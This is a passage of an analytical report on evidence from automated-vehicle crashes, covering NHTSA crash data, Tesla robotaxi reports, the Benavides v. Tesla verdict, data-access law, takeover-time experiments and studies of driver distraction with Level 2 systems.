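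In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it hit the car in front. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash between them has one car in front and one behind. The comparison strongly favors the software, but it is fair only if being hit from behind depends solely on how much a car drives. A car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, which makes its ratio look better. Jang looked for this bias by checking whether the automated cars were unusually likely to be stationary when hit, and they weren't. The check is weak, because a car hit in the middle of sharp braking is still moving.

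Some of the study's most useful findings are about the traps in the data:

- Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Anyone who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
- In 791 crashes a tow truck removed only the automated car, against 159 in which it removed the other vehicle. Fleet operators recover a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage, so a tow is a poor measure of severity.
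- Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared, against 66% of the human ones. But more than half of the driverless cars had nobody in them to hurt. Counting only those with passengers raises 28% to 44% and removes about 42% of the gap.

Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' written narratives. Its classifications matched the crash type implied by the separate data fields 74% of the time. It was much less accurate at identifying which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang had instructed the model to use the points of contact alone, and attributes the errors to the way operators frame events. For the rear-end result, Jang used the damage fields instead. Of 112 crashes in which the data fields recorded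 an airbag deployment, at least 20 had a narrative that did not mention it.

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, combined crash reports on Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles, 2,380 after cleaning. They used an algorithm to sort the crashes into four groups, then searched each group for conditions that tend to occur together. Most of the crashes happened between 2 and 7 p.m., and most happened in daylight and clear weather. Without mileage data, these patterns may show only when people use these cars. The researchers also gave each category an arbitrary number, so "rain" can count as closer to "fog" than to "snow" for no physical reason. They filled gaps in numerical fields with the most common value. The company with the best telematics dominates the dataset, so it can't provide the nationally representative picture the paper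 aims for.

### Tesla's robotaxi narratives

The order lets a company ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still receives the full text, but an outsider may learn that a car hit a fixed object in Austin without learning how.

Tesla had asked for redactions in its robotaxi crash reports, but unredacted versions became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* summarises TechCrunch's findings from them. In at least two of the crashes, both in Austin, a remote employee was driving. Each car had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a temporary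 barricade at a building site at about 9 mph.

With the narratives hidden, both crashes could easily look like software failures. They are in the files because of the 30-second rule, but a remote operator was driving, not the software or the person in the seat. An investigator would want to know what the operator could see, how long the video and commands took to travel, and whether the monitor in the seat tried to brake. Waymo's agents, like the one who answered "No" about the school bus, advise the software, whereas Tesla's operators can drive the car, so a delay in the connection lengthens its stopping distance. Half a second of delay at 9 mph adds two metres.

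Other narratives described robotaxis clipping the mirrors of other vehicles and, in one case, hitting a dog, which survived. A competitor probably could not have learned anything useful from any of these narratives.

### The missing file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Lawyers who know what to ask for can demand far more than a summary report. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the main dispute over evidence was about a file Tesla said it did not have.

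On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

According to evidence at the trial, the car gathered video and data from the crash into one file within minutes, uploaded it to Tesla and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find the file. They then turned to the car's Autopilot computer. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of its location, and the contents survive until new data overwrites them. In 2024 an independent security researcher, known online as greentheonly, examined a copy of the computer's storage and found the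 data, along with traces of the upload. Tesla then located the file on its servers. Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

The plaintiffs already had evidence of the car's speed and McGee's use of the pedals. The recovered file also showed what the software had been processing. Their experts used it to argue that Autopilot had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it but had not braked or warned McGee. They also argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on that kind of road, since the company had designed Autopilot's steering function for motorways.

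Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted that he had been looking for his phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking while the software continued to steer. Tesla maintained that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The pedal data support Tesla's account of the override, but they don't explain why there was no warning, because pressing the accelerator would not have prevented one.

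On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn about its risks. The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, making its share about $43 million. It assigned the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

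The manufacturer had received the data within minutes, but the plaintiffs needed five years, a lawsuit and an unusually skilled outsider to get the same data. Nobody can tell how much the recovered file influenced the jury.

### Who may read the data

In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Other people need the owner's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that does not identify anyone. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available. The Act does not extend the same ownership to the other data a car stores or transmits, which include most of the evidence about automation.

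| Who wants the data | Event data recorder | Automation modules and telematics |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owns the data and can have it read | No general federal right to a readable copy |
| Police | Owner's consent or a court's permission | Legal authority, and usually the manufacturer's help to decode the data |
| NTSB | Can read it for an investigation without the owner's consent | Can issue a subpoena, but may still need the manufacturer's help |
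| NHTSA | Can read it for an investigation without the owner's consent | Can order the company to supply it |
| Insurer | Owner's consent or a court's permission | Depends on the owner, the insurance contract or a court |
| Manufacturer | Owner's consent or a court's permission | Already has whatever the car uploaded, and knows how to decode the rest |

The practical obstacle is often decoding the data, as it was with Ford's modules. A legal right to a file is of little use to an owner who cannot interpret it.

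Owners in the EU have had a wider right since the Data Act began to apply in September 2025. People who use a connected product, including a car, can obtain the data it generates and share them with, for example, an insurer or an independent expert. The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not information that a company derives with its own complex software. The Act's preamble gives sensor fusion as an example. An owner might therefore obtain a speed or temperature reading but not the list of objects that the car compiled by combining its sensor data, which investigators most need when a car has braked late.

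### Should the manufacturer control access?

Privacy is the best argument for restricting access. A car's records can reveal where someone lives, whom they visited and what they were doing at the wheel, and its outward cameras film people who never agreed to it. Manufacturers also worry that an interface that lets anyone read a car's computers could help an attacker break into them, and a detailed log of classifications and thresholds could show a rival how the software works. Outsiders can also misread logs, as they might have done with the default value "Moving" in the Philadelphia data.

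These are good reasons not to publish every log, but much weaker reasons to withhold data from a court or a safety board, since both can protect confidential material. Privacy is no reason to deny owners their own data. A manufacturer could also explain how to decode its data without opening the car to remote access.

The argument against leaving crash data under the manufacturer's control is that the manufacturer may be the defendant. It decides which servers to search and how thoroughly, and when it reports that a file does not exist, the other side can rarely check. This is a problem even when the company acts in good faith. Uber and Ford both cooperated with NTSB, but investigators still had to rely on the company whose product they were investigating. Even in the crash reports required by the Standing General Order, the company writes the narrative.

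American policy may change. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA opened a public docket on guidance for automated vehicles, including remote assistance and what should happen after a crash. The same month, Transportation Secretary Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing initiatives. Neither step gives crash victims or vehicle owners a right to the software's records.

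### Britain's independent inspectors

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes some of this control away from the manufacturer by creating statutory inspectors for incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their role is to identify and reduce risks, and the Act specifically excludes establishing blame or liability. Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators already work on this principle, which is meant to make people more willing to explain what went wrong.

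The inspectors can, however, enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information, and obstructing them is an offence. In a case like Key Largo, an inspector could go directly to the company's servers instead of waiting for the company to report what it had found. Inspectors will still need engineers who can decode the data, and may have to get that help from the manufacturer.

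They have no track record yet, as the Act is not due to be fully in force until the second half of 2027. Their remit follows the Act's definition of self-driving, so it excludes crashes involving only Level 2 cars. If a Model S on Autopilot killed someone in Britain, the police would investigate and would have to get the software's records from Tesla.

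## Experiments on how drivers take back control

A car's records may show that a driver braked 3.4 seconds after a takeover request. To judge whether that was slow, an investigator, inspector or court needs to know how long other people take in similar conditions. Researchers have measured this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator and works on a distracting task while the software drives. The system issues a takeover request a set number of seconds, called the time budget, before the car would reach an obstacle or a limit of the automation. The researchers measure the takeover time, from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking, and then how well the person drives.

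In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 32 BMW employees aged 19 to 57. They told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. The simulated car drove at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while the driver did a visually demanding task on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a crash blocking the lane. At that moment the car sounded a tone and displayed an icon. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. A separate group encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no alarm.

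| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Hardest braking or swerving after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Hardest braking or swerving after manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds to take over waited about one second longer before acting. They still manoeuvred roughly three times as harshly as people who had been driving all along. Few in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but if another car had been in the blind spot, some of them could have hit it.

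The experiment provides stronger evidence that seven seconds did not restore normal driving than that seven seconds is safer than five. Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers who had already noticed the accident, leaving only 28 in the analysis, so the difference in harshness between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance.

### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some studies measure takeover time until the driver's hands reach the wheel. Others measure it until the driver makes a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Gold and colleagues chose those thresholds to exclude accidental touches and small corrections.

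The distinction matters because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position changes little between situations. Liang and colleagues suggest that this part of the response may be a reflex. If drivers return their hands to the wheel about as quickly on a crowded road as on an empty one, investigators can infer little from a hands-on signal in a crash log about what the driver had understood. Even a deliberate swerve is weak evidence of awareness, as the missing shoulder checks showed.

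In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) looked at what happens after the handover. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers then had control for a minute before the automation came back on.

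Drivers steered similarly after both kinds of handover. They made few corrections for the first 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road ahead, and their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

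Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds, when drivers steered little, as a delay before they really resumed control. That is plausible, but a car that software has left in the middle of a gently curving lane needs little correction at first, even from an alert driver. None of the study's three drives was manual throughout, so there is no normal steering to compare with. The 40 seconds therefore measure how long driving stays unsettled, not how much notice a driver needs to avoid an obstacle.

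The study also found that people drove more steadily after the six-minute handovers, which they could predict. But the unpredictable handovers happened only when drivers were already looking away, so inattention may explain the difference just as well as surprise does.

### When there is no hurry

Most experiments put an obstacle in front of the car, but *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied handovers with no time pressure, like those before a planned motorway exit. The 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

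The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond sooner. The simulator gave no reason to rush, and finishing a paragraph before taking the wheel is sensible if the car is still driving safely. On the road, a Level 3 car under UN rules may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request, so the car could be slowing to a stop before an unhurried driver takes over. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to consider the range of times, not just the average.

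### What makes people slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which together reported average takeover times for 520 sets of conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that spread reflects how much time drivers had. Drivers who had to brake for a sudden red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds in another. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. When drivers have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over.

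To isolate other influences, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average differences.

| Condition | Effect on takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower | Six or more |
| Task on a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 s slower | Five or fewer |
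| Other traffic present | 0.49 s slower | Five or fewer |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower | Six or more |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster | Five or fewer |
| Any request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more |

Watching a film on a fixed screen delays drivers much less than using a handheld phone. Zhang cites separate work that found moving the arms from a task to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. A cabin photograph of the driver's hands may therefore be as useful to an investigator as the record of their gaze.

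Age had no consistent effect across the six studies that compared age groups, which included people in their twenties and people around 70. In their review, Liang and colleagues contrast two experiments. Körber and colleagues (2016) found almost no difference between young and old drivers in an urgent takeover. Li and colleagues (2018), who had drivers read before a takeover that was not urgent, measured 3.6 seconds for younger people and 4.3 for older ones. The older drivers may have been slower, or just more careful when they had the time. Zhang and colleagues wanted more research on drivers over 80.

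There is much less evidence on sleepy drivers. The 1.19-second delay probably understates the effect of real sleep, because an awake volunteer who closes their eyes on instruction can still hear and understand an alarm. Most papers in the meta-analysis did not record how drowsy people were. Liang and colleagues note that a driver can be tired from long, boring monitoring without being sleepy, and that either state may make the driver slower to regain awareness.

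### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

Seven seconds is a common time budget in these experiments. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so the obstacle is 233 metres away when the alarm sounds. If the car holds its speed until the driver brakes at 8 m/s², it then needs 69 metres to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 143 m | Stops with 74 m to spare |
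| 4.9 s | 70 m | Just stops |
| 5.5 s | 50 m | Hits at about 63 km/h |
| 6.0 s | 33 m | Hits at about 87 km/h |

The average driver in the meta-analysis takes 2.7 seconds and stops with plenty of room. The average would also be 2.7 seconds if nine drivers took 2.3 seconds and a tenth took 6, but the tenth would hit the obstacle at 87 km/h. The other nine being quicker than necessary would not offset that crash.

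The latest moment for braking is the time budget minus the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Here that is 7 − 33.3/16, or 4.9 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it falls to 3.7 seconds.

Körber's experiment used the same speed and time budget, so its results give a rough idea of how many drivers would be too late. Takeover times averaged 2.58 seconds (standard deviation 0.97) for young drivers with no other task in light traffic, and 3.66 seconds (standard deviation 1.24) for those on the phone in heavy traffic. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, as a log-normal curve does. If they follow that curve, about one driver in 40 in the easier condition and one in seven in the harder one would take more than 4.9 seconds and be too late to stop. That share is almost six times as high in the harder condition, although the average takeover time is only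 about 40% longer. On the wet road, more than two in five drivers in the harder condition would be too late.

These shares are estimates for braking alone, but a driver could also swerve. Moving 3.5 metres sideways, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4 m/s², takes about 1.9 seconds, or 62 metres. That is slightly less than the car needs to stop on a dry road, but the next lane has to be free. A car that complies with UN Regulation 157 would brake by itself for a stationary vehicle, so the example fits a car whose software has missed the obstacle or holds its speed until the driver takes over.

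### How long should the budget be?

Gold and colleagues' results suggested that even seven seconds was tight for a distracted driver, and later experiments have not produced an agreed figure. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. For the ten that reported takeover times, they subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget. The remainder, which they call a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre, averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

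That average buffer depends partly on which time budgets the researchers chose to test, because eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. One study, which recommended 15 seconds, has a buffer of almost 12 seconds. Without it, the average falls to 5.3 seconds.

Liang and colleagues argue that time budgets can also be too long, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may dismiss it as a false alarm. They describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse. There is good evidence for the improvement, but the studies they cite for the decline show only that extra time eventually stopped improving safety. In another study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

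They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long each individual driver will need and adds a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) pursues the idea with a simulator experiment in Delft, in which the car travelled at 100 km/h and gave a fixed seven-second warning. Participants were doing a memory task when each takeover request came.

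An adaptive budget works only if the car can issue the takeover request earlier. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map, but not for a wreck its sensors have only just detected. The prediction may also depend on a driver-monitoring camera, and the one in the Philadelphia Ford rated the driver as attentive when she was probably looking at her phone.

Other recent experiments measure more than speed. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) varied the traffic and the distracting task across nine takeovers per person and had participants rate each one afterwards. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used motion sensors on the pedals and steering wheel to model the first seconds after a handover, when Gold's drivers braked and swerved so hard. However, its 41 volunteers came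 from a local university and had an average age of 23, so the model may not describe older drivers well.

### Do better alerts help?

Sound and vibration both work much better than a visual signal alone, which a driver looking at a phone can easily miss. Each cut takeover time by 1.41 seconds on average in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, though five or fewer studies tested each. UN Regulation 157 requires sound or vibration alongside the visual signal.

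Further refinements bring much smaller gains. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019) that tried every combination of light, sound and vibration. People watching a video responded in an average of 2.42 seconds to light alone, 2.23 to sound alone and 1.97 to both together. Adding vibration to light and sound reduced the average to 1.95 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in the 0.02 seconds saved.

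An alert can also point towards the hazard, which partly explains why the car needs the driver. Zhang and colleagues found that such alerts did not shorten takeover time, but noted that they might still improve what the driver does next. That would matter more than saving a few tenths of a second, because Gold's drivers acted in time to avoid the wreck but often did not check the lane they were moving into.

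*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) examines takeover requests that adapt to the situation, shown either on a head-up display in the driver's line of sight or on a display lower down. Drivers did not face exactly the same critical scenarios with each display, which weakens the comparison. The paper recommends repeating the experiment with a separate group of drivers for each display, so that the scenarios can match.

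Zhang and colleagues instead recommend training drivers to take over, keeping them off handheld devices when a takeover request could be urgent, and building sensors with a longer range. Unlike an alarm, longer-range sensors give the driver more time to take over.

### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more slowly in a simulator than on the road because they feel less danger. But volunteers also know that something will happen, which makes them respond faster. In the Delft experiments, each volunteer received nine takeover requests, always within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting. A car owner may go months without a request and half forget what the alarm means.

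In *Your Interface, Your Control*, participants responded fast enough to suggest that they took the task seriously, but the paper acknowledges that their times might be shorter than on a real road, where requests to take back control are rare. Longer stretches of automated driving only partly addressed this, because some participants could still guess roughly when the next request would come.

The published averages also leave out drivers who didn't respond within the time budget, since they have no takeover time to report. These drivers are the most likely to crash, and Zhang and colleagues warn that leaving them out makes people look faster than they are.

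Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Much of the other research outside simulators has taken place on closed test tracks, which have no ordinary traffic. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) is one of the few studies that compared a simulator with public roads. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways with Autopilot on and a safety driver beside them, while 26 others used a simulator. Neither group faced an urgent situation.

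| Time to resume control | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The road drivers were about 1.5 seconds faster than the simulator drivers, but the road itself may not be the reason. To take back control, simulator drivers had to press a button on a central touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and been told to keep track of Autopilot's status. They were prompted to hand over or take back control every 30 to 45 seconds, so the trial did not test how people respond to a rare request.

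Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators have high "relative validity", meaning they get the direction and relative size of effects right even if the times differ. Their main evidence is a strong correlation between the simulator and road times. But they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before calculating it, and any two lists in ascending order will tend to correlate strongly. The result suggests that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it doesn't test whether something that slows people in a simulator, such as a phone in the hand, also slows them on the road.

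Zhang and colleagues more cautiously suggest that simulator times may not match real ones, but the direction of the effects may still hold. That is a reasonable working assumption for large, physically obvious effects, such as the time it takes to put down a tablet, but there is less reason to trust it for effects that depend on fear or surprise.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Car owners may not be as quick. Google, for example, reported 0.84 seconds for its prototypes, but its drivers were professionals whose job was to watch for failures.

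### Did this driver have a fair chance?

To apply these results to a crash, an investigator can first calculate how quickly the driver had to act, as with the 4.9 seconds above. They can then estimate how many people would have acted in time, using experiments with a similar time budget, alarm, distracting task and amount of traffic. An average of all 129 studies is a poor substitute because it mixes sudden emergencies with minute-long countdowns.

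Zhang and colleagues' statistical model estimates an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car, with an audible alarm and a driver looking at a fixed screen. The estimate is 2.71 seconds when the driver is holding a device, and 1.62 seconds for a Level 2 car.

In the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, the warning came between two and four seconds before impact. A four-second warning would have given the driver about 2.3 seconds to react and still stop in time with full braking on a dry road, which most people in a Level 2 car could probably manage. A two-second warning would have left less than 0.3 seconds, shorter than the average reaction time in any of the 520 sets of conditions. Whether it is fair to blame the driver for not stopping therefore depends much more on when the warning came than on which experiment an expert chooses.

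Many Level 2 crashes involve no takeover request, so there is no obvious moment from which to time the driver's response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) instead measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's logged disengagement. An investigator can use the same method to establish the order of events, but needs a reconstruction of the sightlines, like the one NTSB made in Philadelphia, to establish when the driver could first have seen the danger.

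Response times also need careful interpretation. A driver who braked after one second may not have looked behind first, and short times often come from the most dangerous situations. Four seconds is slower than the overall average of 2.7 seconds, but an expert witness would be misusing that average by treating it as proof of negligence. Among Körber's young drivers who were on the phone in heavy traffic, four seconds was only slightly slower than average.

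## How drivers behave with these systems on the road

Researchers also film drivers on ordinary trips, such as a commute on which the driver may have used a Level 2 system dozens of times before. Crash reports can't replace this footage because police usually fail to note that a driver was talking, texting or fiddling with a phone, according to an August 2026 report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

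### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed for use with at least one hand on the wheel. The team published a journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, in 2025, but the recordings date from 2016 to 2019.

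Analysts coded 138.8 hours of video from motorways and similar roads. They looked for moments when drivers had both hands off the wheel or were doing "visual-manual" tasks, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

| Group | Manual driving: time on these tasks, weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Pilot Assist: time on these tasks, weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2, then 3–4 |
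|---|---|---|---|
| A, original software | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B, after the first update | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C, after both updates | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with the system than without it, but after two weeks their distraction with it had more than tripled. Group C did other tasks for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

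The last column is a reason for caution. In the second fortnight, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes and were distracted for a quarter of that time, or nine minutes. They spent nearly all of those nine minutes eating, grooming or doing similar tasks, so a couple of long meals could have produced the result. Of the six comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving (three groups over two fortnights), only two show a statistically clear increase in distraction, group B's in the second fortnight and group C's in the first.

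Hands-off driving followed no common pattern either. With Pilot Assist on, it rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time in group A, and from 1.5% to 2.0% in group C. It almost never happened in group B.

The later software may have contributed to group C's behaviour, because the updates kept the automated steering on more continuously. But group C also drove about twice as much as either of the other groups, and its training emphasised the benefits of the systems, while the others heard more about the limits. The measure is also broad. Group C's drivers held a phone for 9.0% of all their driving time but manipulated one for only 0.5%, and a person holding a phone may still be watching the road.

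### Who switches the system on, and when

Reagan and colleagues compared each driver's behaviour with and without Pilot Assist, which controls for much of the difference between careful and careless drivers, but not for when drivers choose to use the system. A driver might switch it on along an empty motorway and eat a sandwich they would have eaten there anyway, or switch it on to read a message they would otherwise have left until later. The system causes the distraction only in the second case, but the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

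The AAA Foundation (2023), an American road-safety charity, summarised a project in which drivers used Level 2 automation more than 70% of the time over six to eight weeks, but less when driving was demanding.

The Boston trial also had no group that drove the same Volvo for four weeks without Pilot Assist. Such a group would have shown how much people relax just from getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras. Drivers probably did relax this way, since the odds of doing a distracting task during *manual* driving rose by 39% in group A and 53% in group C.

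*Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (2024) compares moments when the system was on with moments when it was available but off, matched by time of day and other conditions. It also counts glances in two ways, because a mirror check takes the eyes off the road ahead but is part of driving. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues added control conditions to six to eight weeks of natural driving and found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting when drivers used automation.

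*Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation, 2025) describes a larger study that plans to analyse recordings of over 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. It should add evidence about motive, because one of its questions is whether people turn the system on when they are about to do something distracting or are getting sleepy.

### Familiarity

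The evidence on new users is less alarming than the evidence on experienced ones. An AAA Foundation experiment measured workload with a detection response task, in which people respond to a signal as fast as they can while driving. The results suggested that Level 2 driving took new users more mental effort than manual driving, and the foundation inferred that they may have been paying more attention to the road. Some of the effort may also have gone into working out what an unfamiliar system was doing. After six weeks of practice, attention to the driving task had fallen significantly, at least on easier roads.

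An earlier project by the foundation and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute filmed drivers who owned cars with these systems and drivers who had borrowed one for four weeks. The owners were more often distracted with the systems on than off, according to 13News Now, while the borrowers were less often distracted with them on, Safe Car News reported. This fits the idea that drivers become less cautious as they get used to the systems, and groups A and B in Boston changed in the same direction. But the owners had chosen their cars, and people who like to do other things while driving may be keener to buy a system that steers.

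The AAA Foundation reported that observers saw signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of video samples from the borrowed cars when both speed and steering assistance were on, compared with 3.4% when neither was. Some of that difference could be due to long, dull motorway trips, where people are more likely both to use the system and to get sleepy.

Drivers also look away for longer. Ebel, Berger and Lingenfelder found that the average glance at a touchscreen was 12% longer when the car controlled either speed or steering, and 20% longer when it controlled both. A 20% increase would turn a one-second glance into 1.2 seconds, but an average can hide a few much longer glances, which matter most when a car ahead has stopped.

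Drivers also learn how to satisfy the alerts. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues at IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Together they received 3,858 attention alerts, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car measured steering force, not touch. Alerts that escalated became much rarer after the first week. The drivers may have become more attentive, or just quicker at nudging the wheel.

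### How IIHS tests the monitoring

A manufacturer can decide how much of this behaviour its car allows. To compare manufacturers' choices, IIHS staff deliberately misuse the systems on test tracks and, where necessary, on public roads with a second employee watching. They cover the camera, hide the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars, they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone.

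Once the driver disengages, IIHS expects the car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third kind or start an emergency procedure to slow the car, and it must begin slowing within 35 seconds. It should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. At 75 mph, a car travels about 335 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

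IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action. Only GM's system met every requirement for emergencies. These ratings are old for car software, and IIHS expected some manufacturers to fix the faults with simple updates.

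The Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both of the fatal crashes that NTSB investigated, met all the IIHS requirements for alert timing. It reacted at once to a covered camera but did not detect that the driver's hands were full, and IIHS rated it poor overall. A car can meet the 10-second limit and still miss inattention broken up by brief glances, because IIHS describes a single, continuous lapse. The San Antonio driver kept glancing up for a fraction of a second, which reset Ford's timer.

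### Euro NCAP's limits on glances

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has partly closed this gap. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. A short distraction is a series of glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, with no look back long enough for the driver to take in the situation.

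The San Antonio driver looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash. A driver who kept looking at it for that share of the time would reach the 10-second total after 12.5 seconds. A system built to this definition should then give a warning, but Ford's never would. At the San Antonio driver's speed, the car would travel about 420 metres before that warning.

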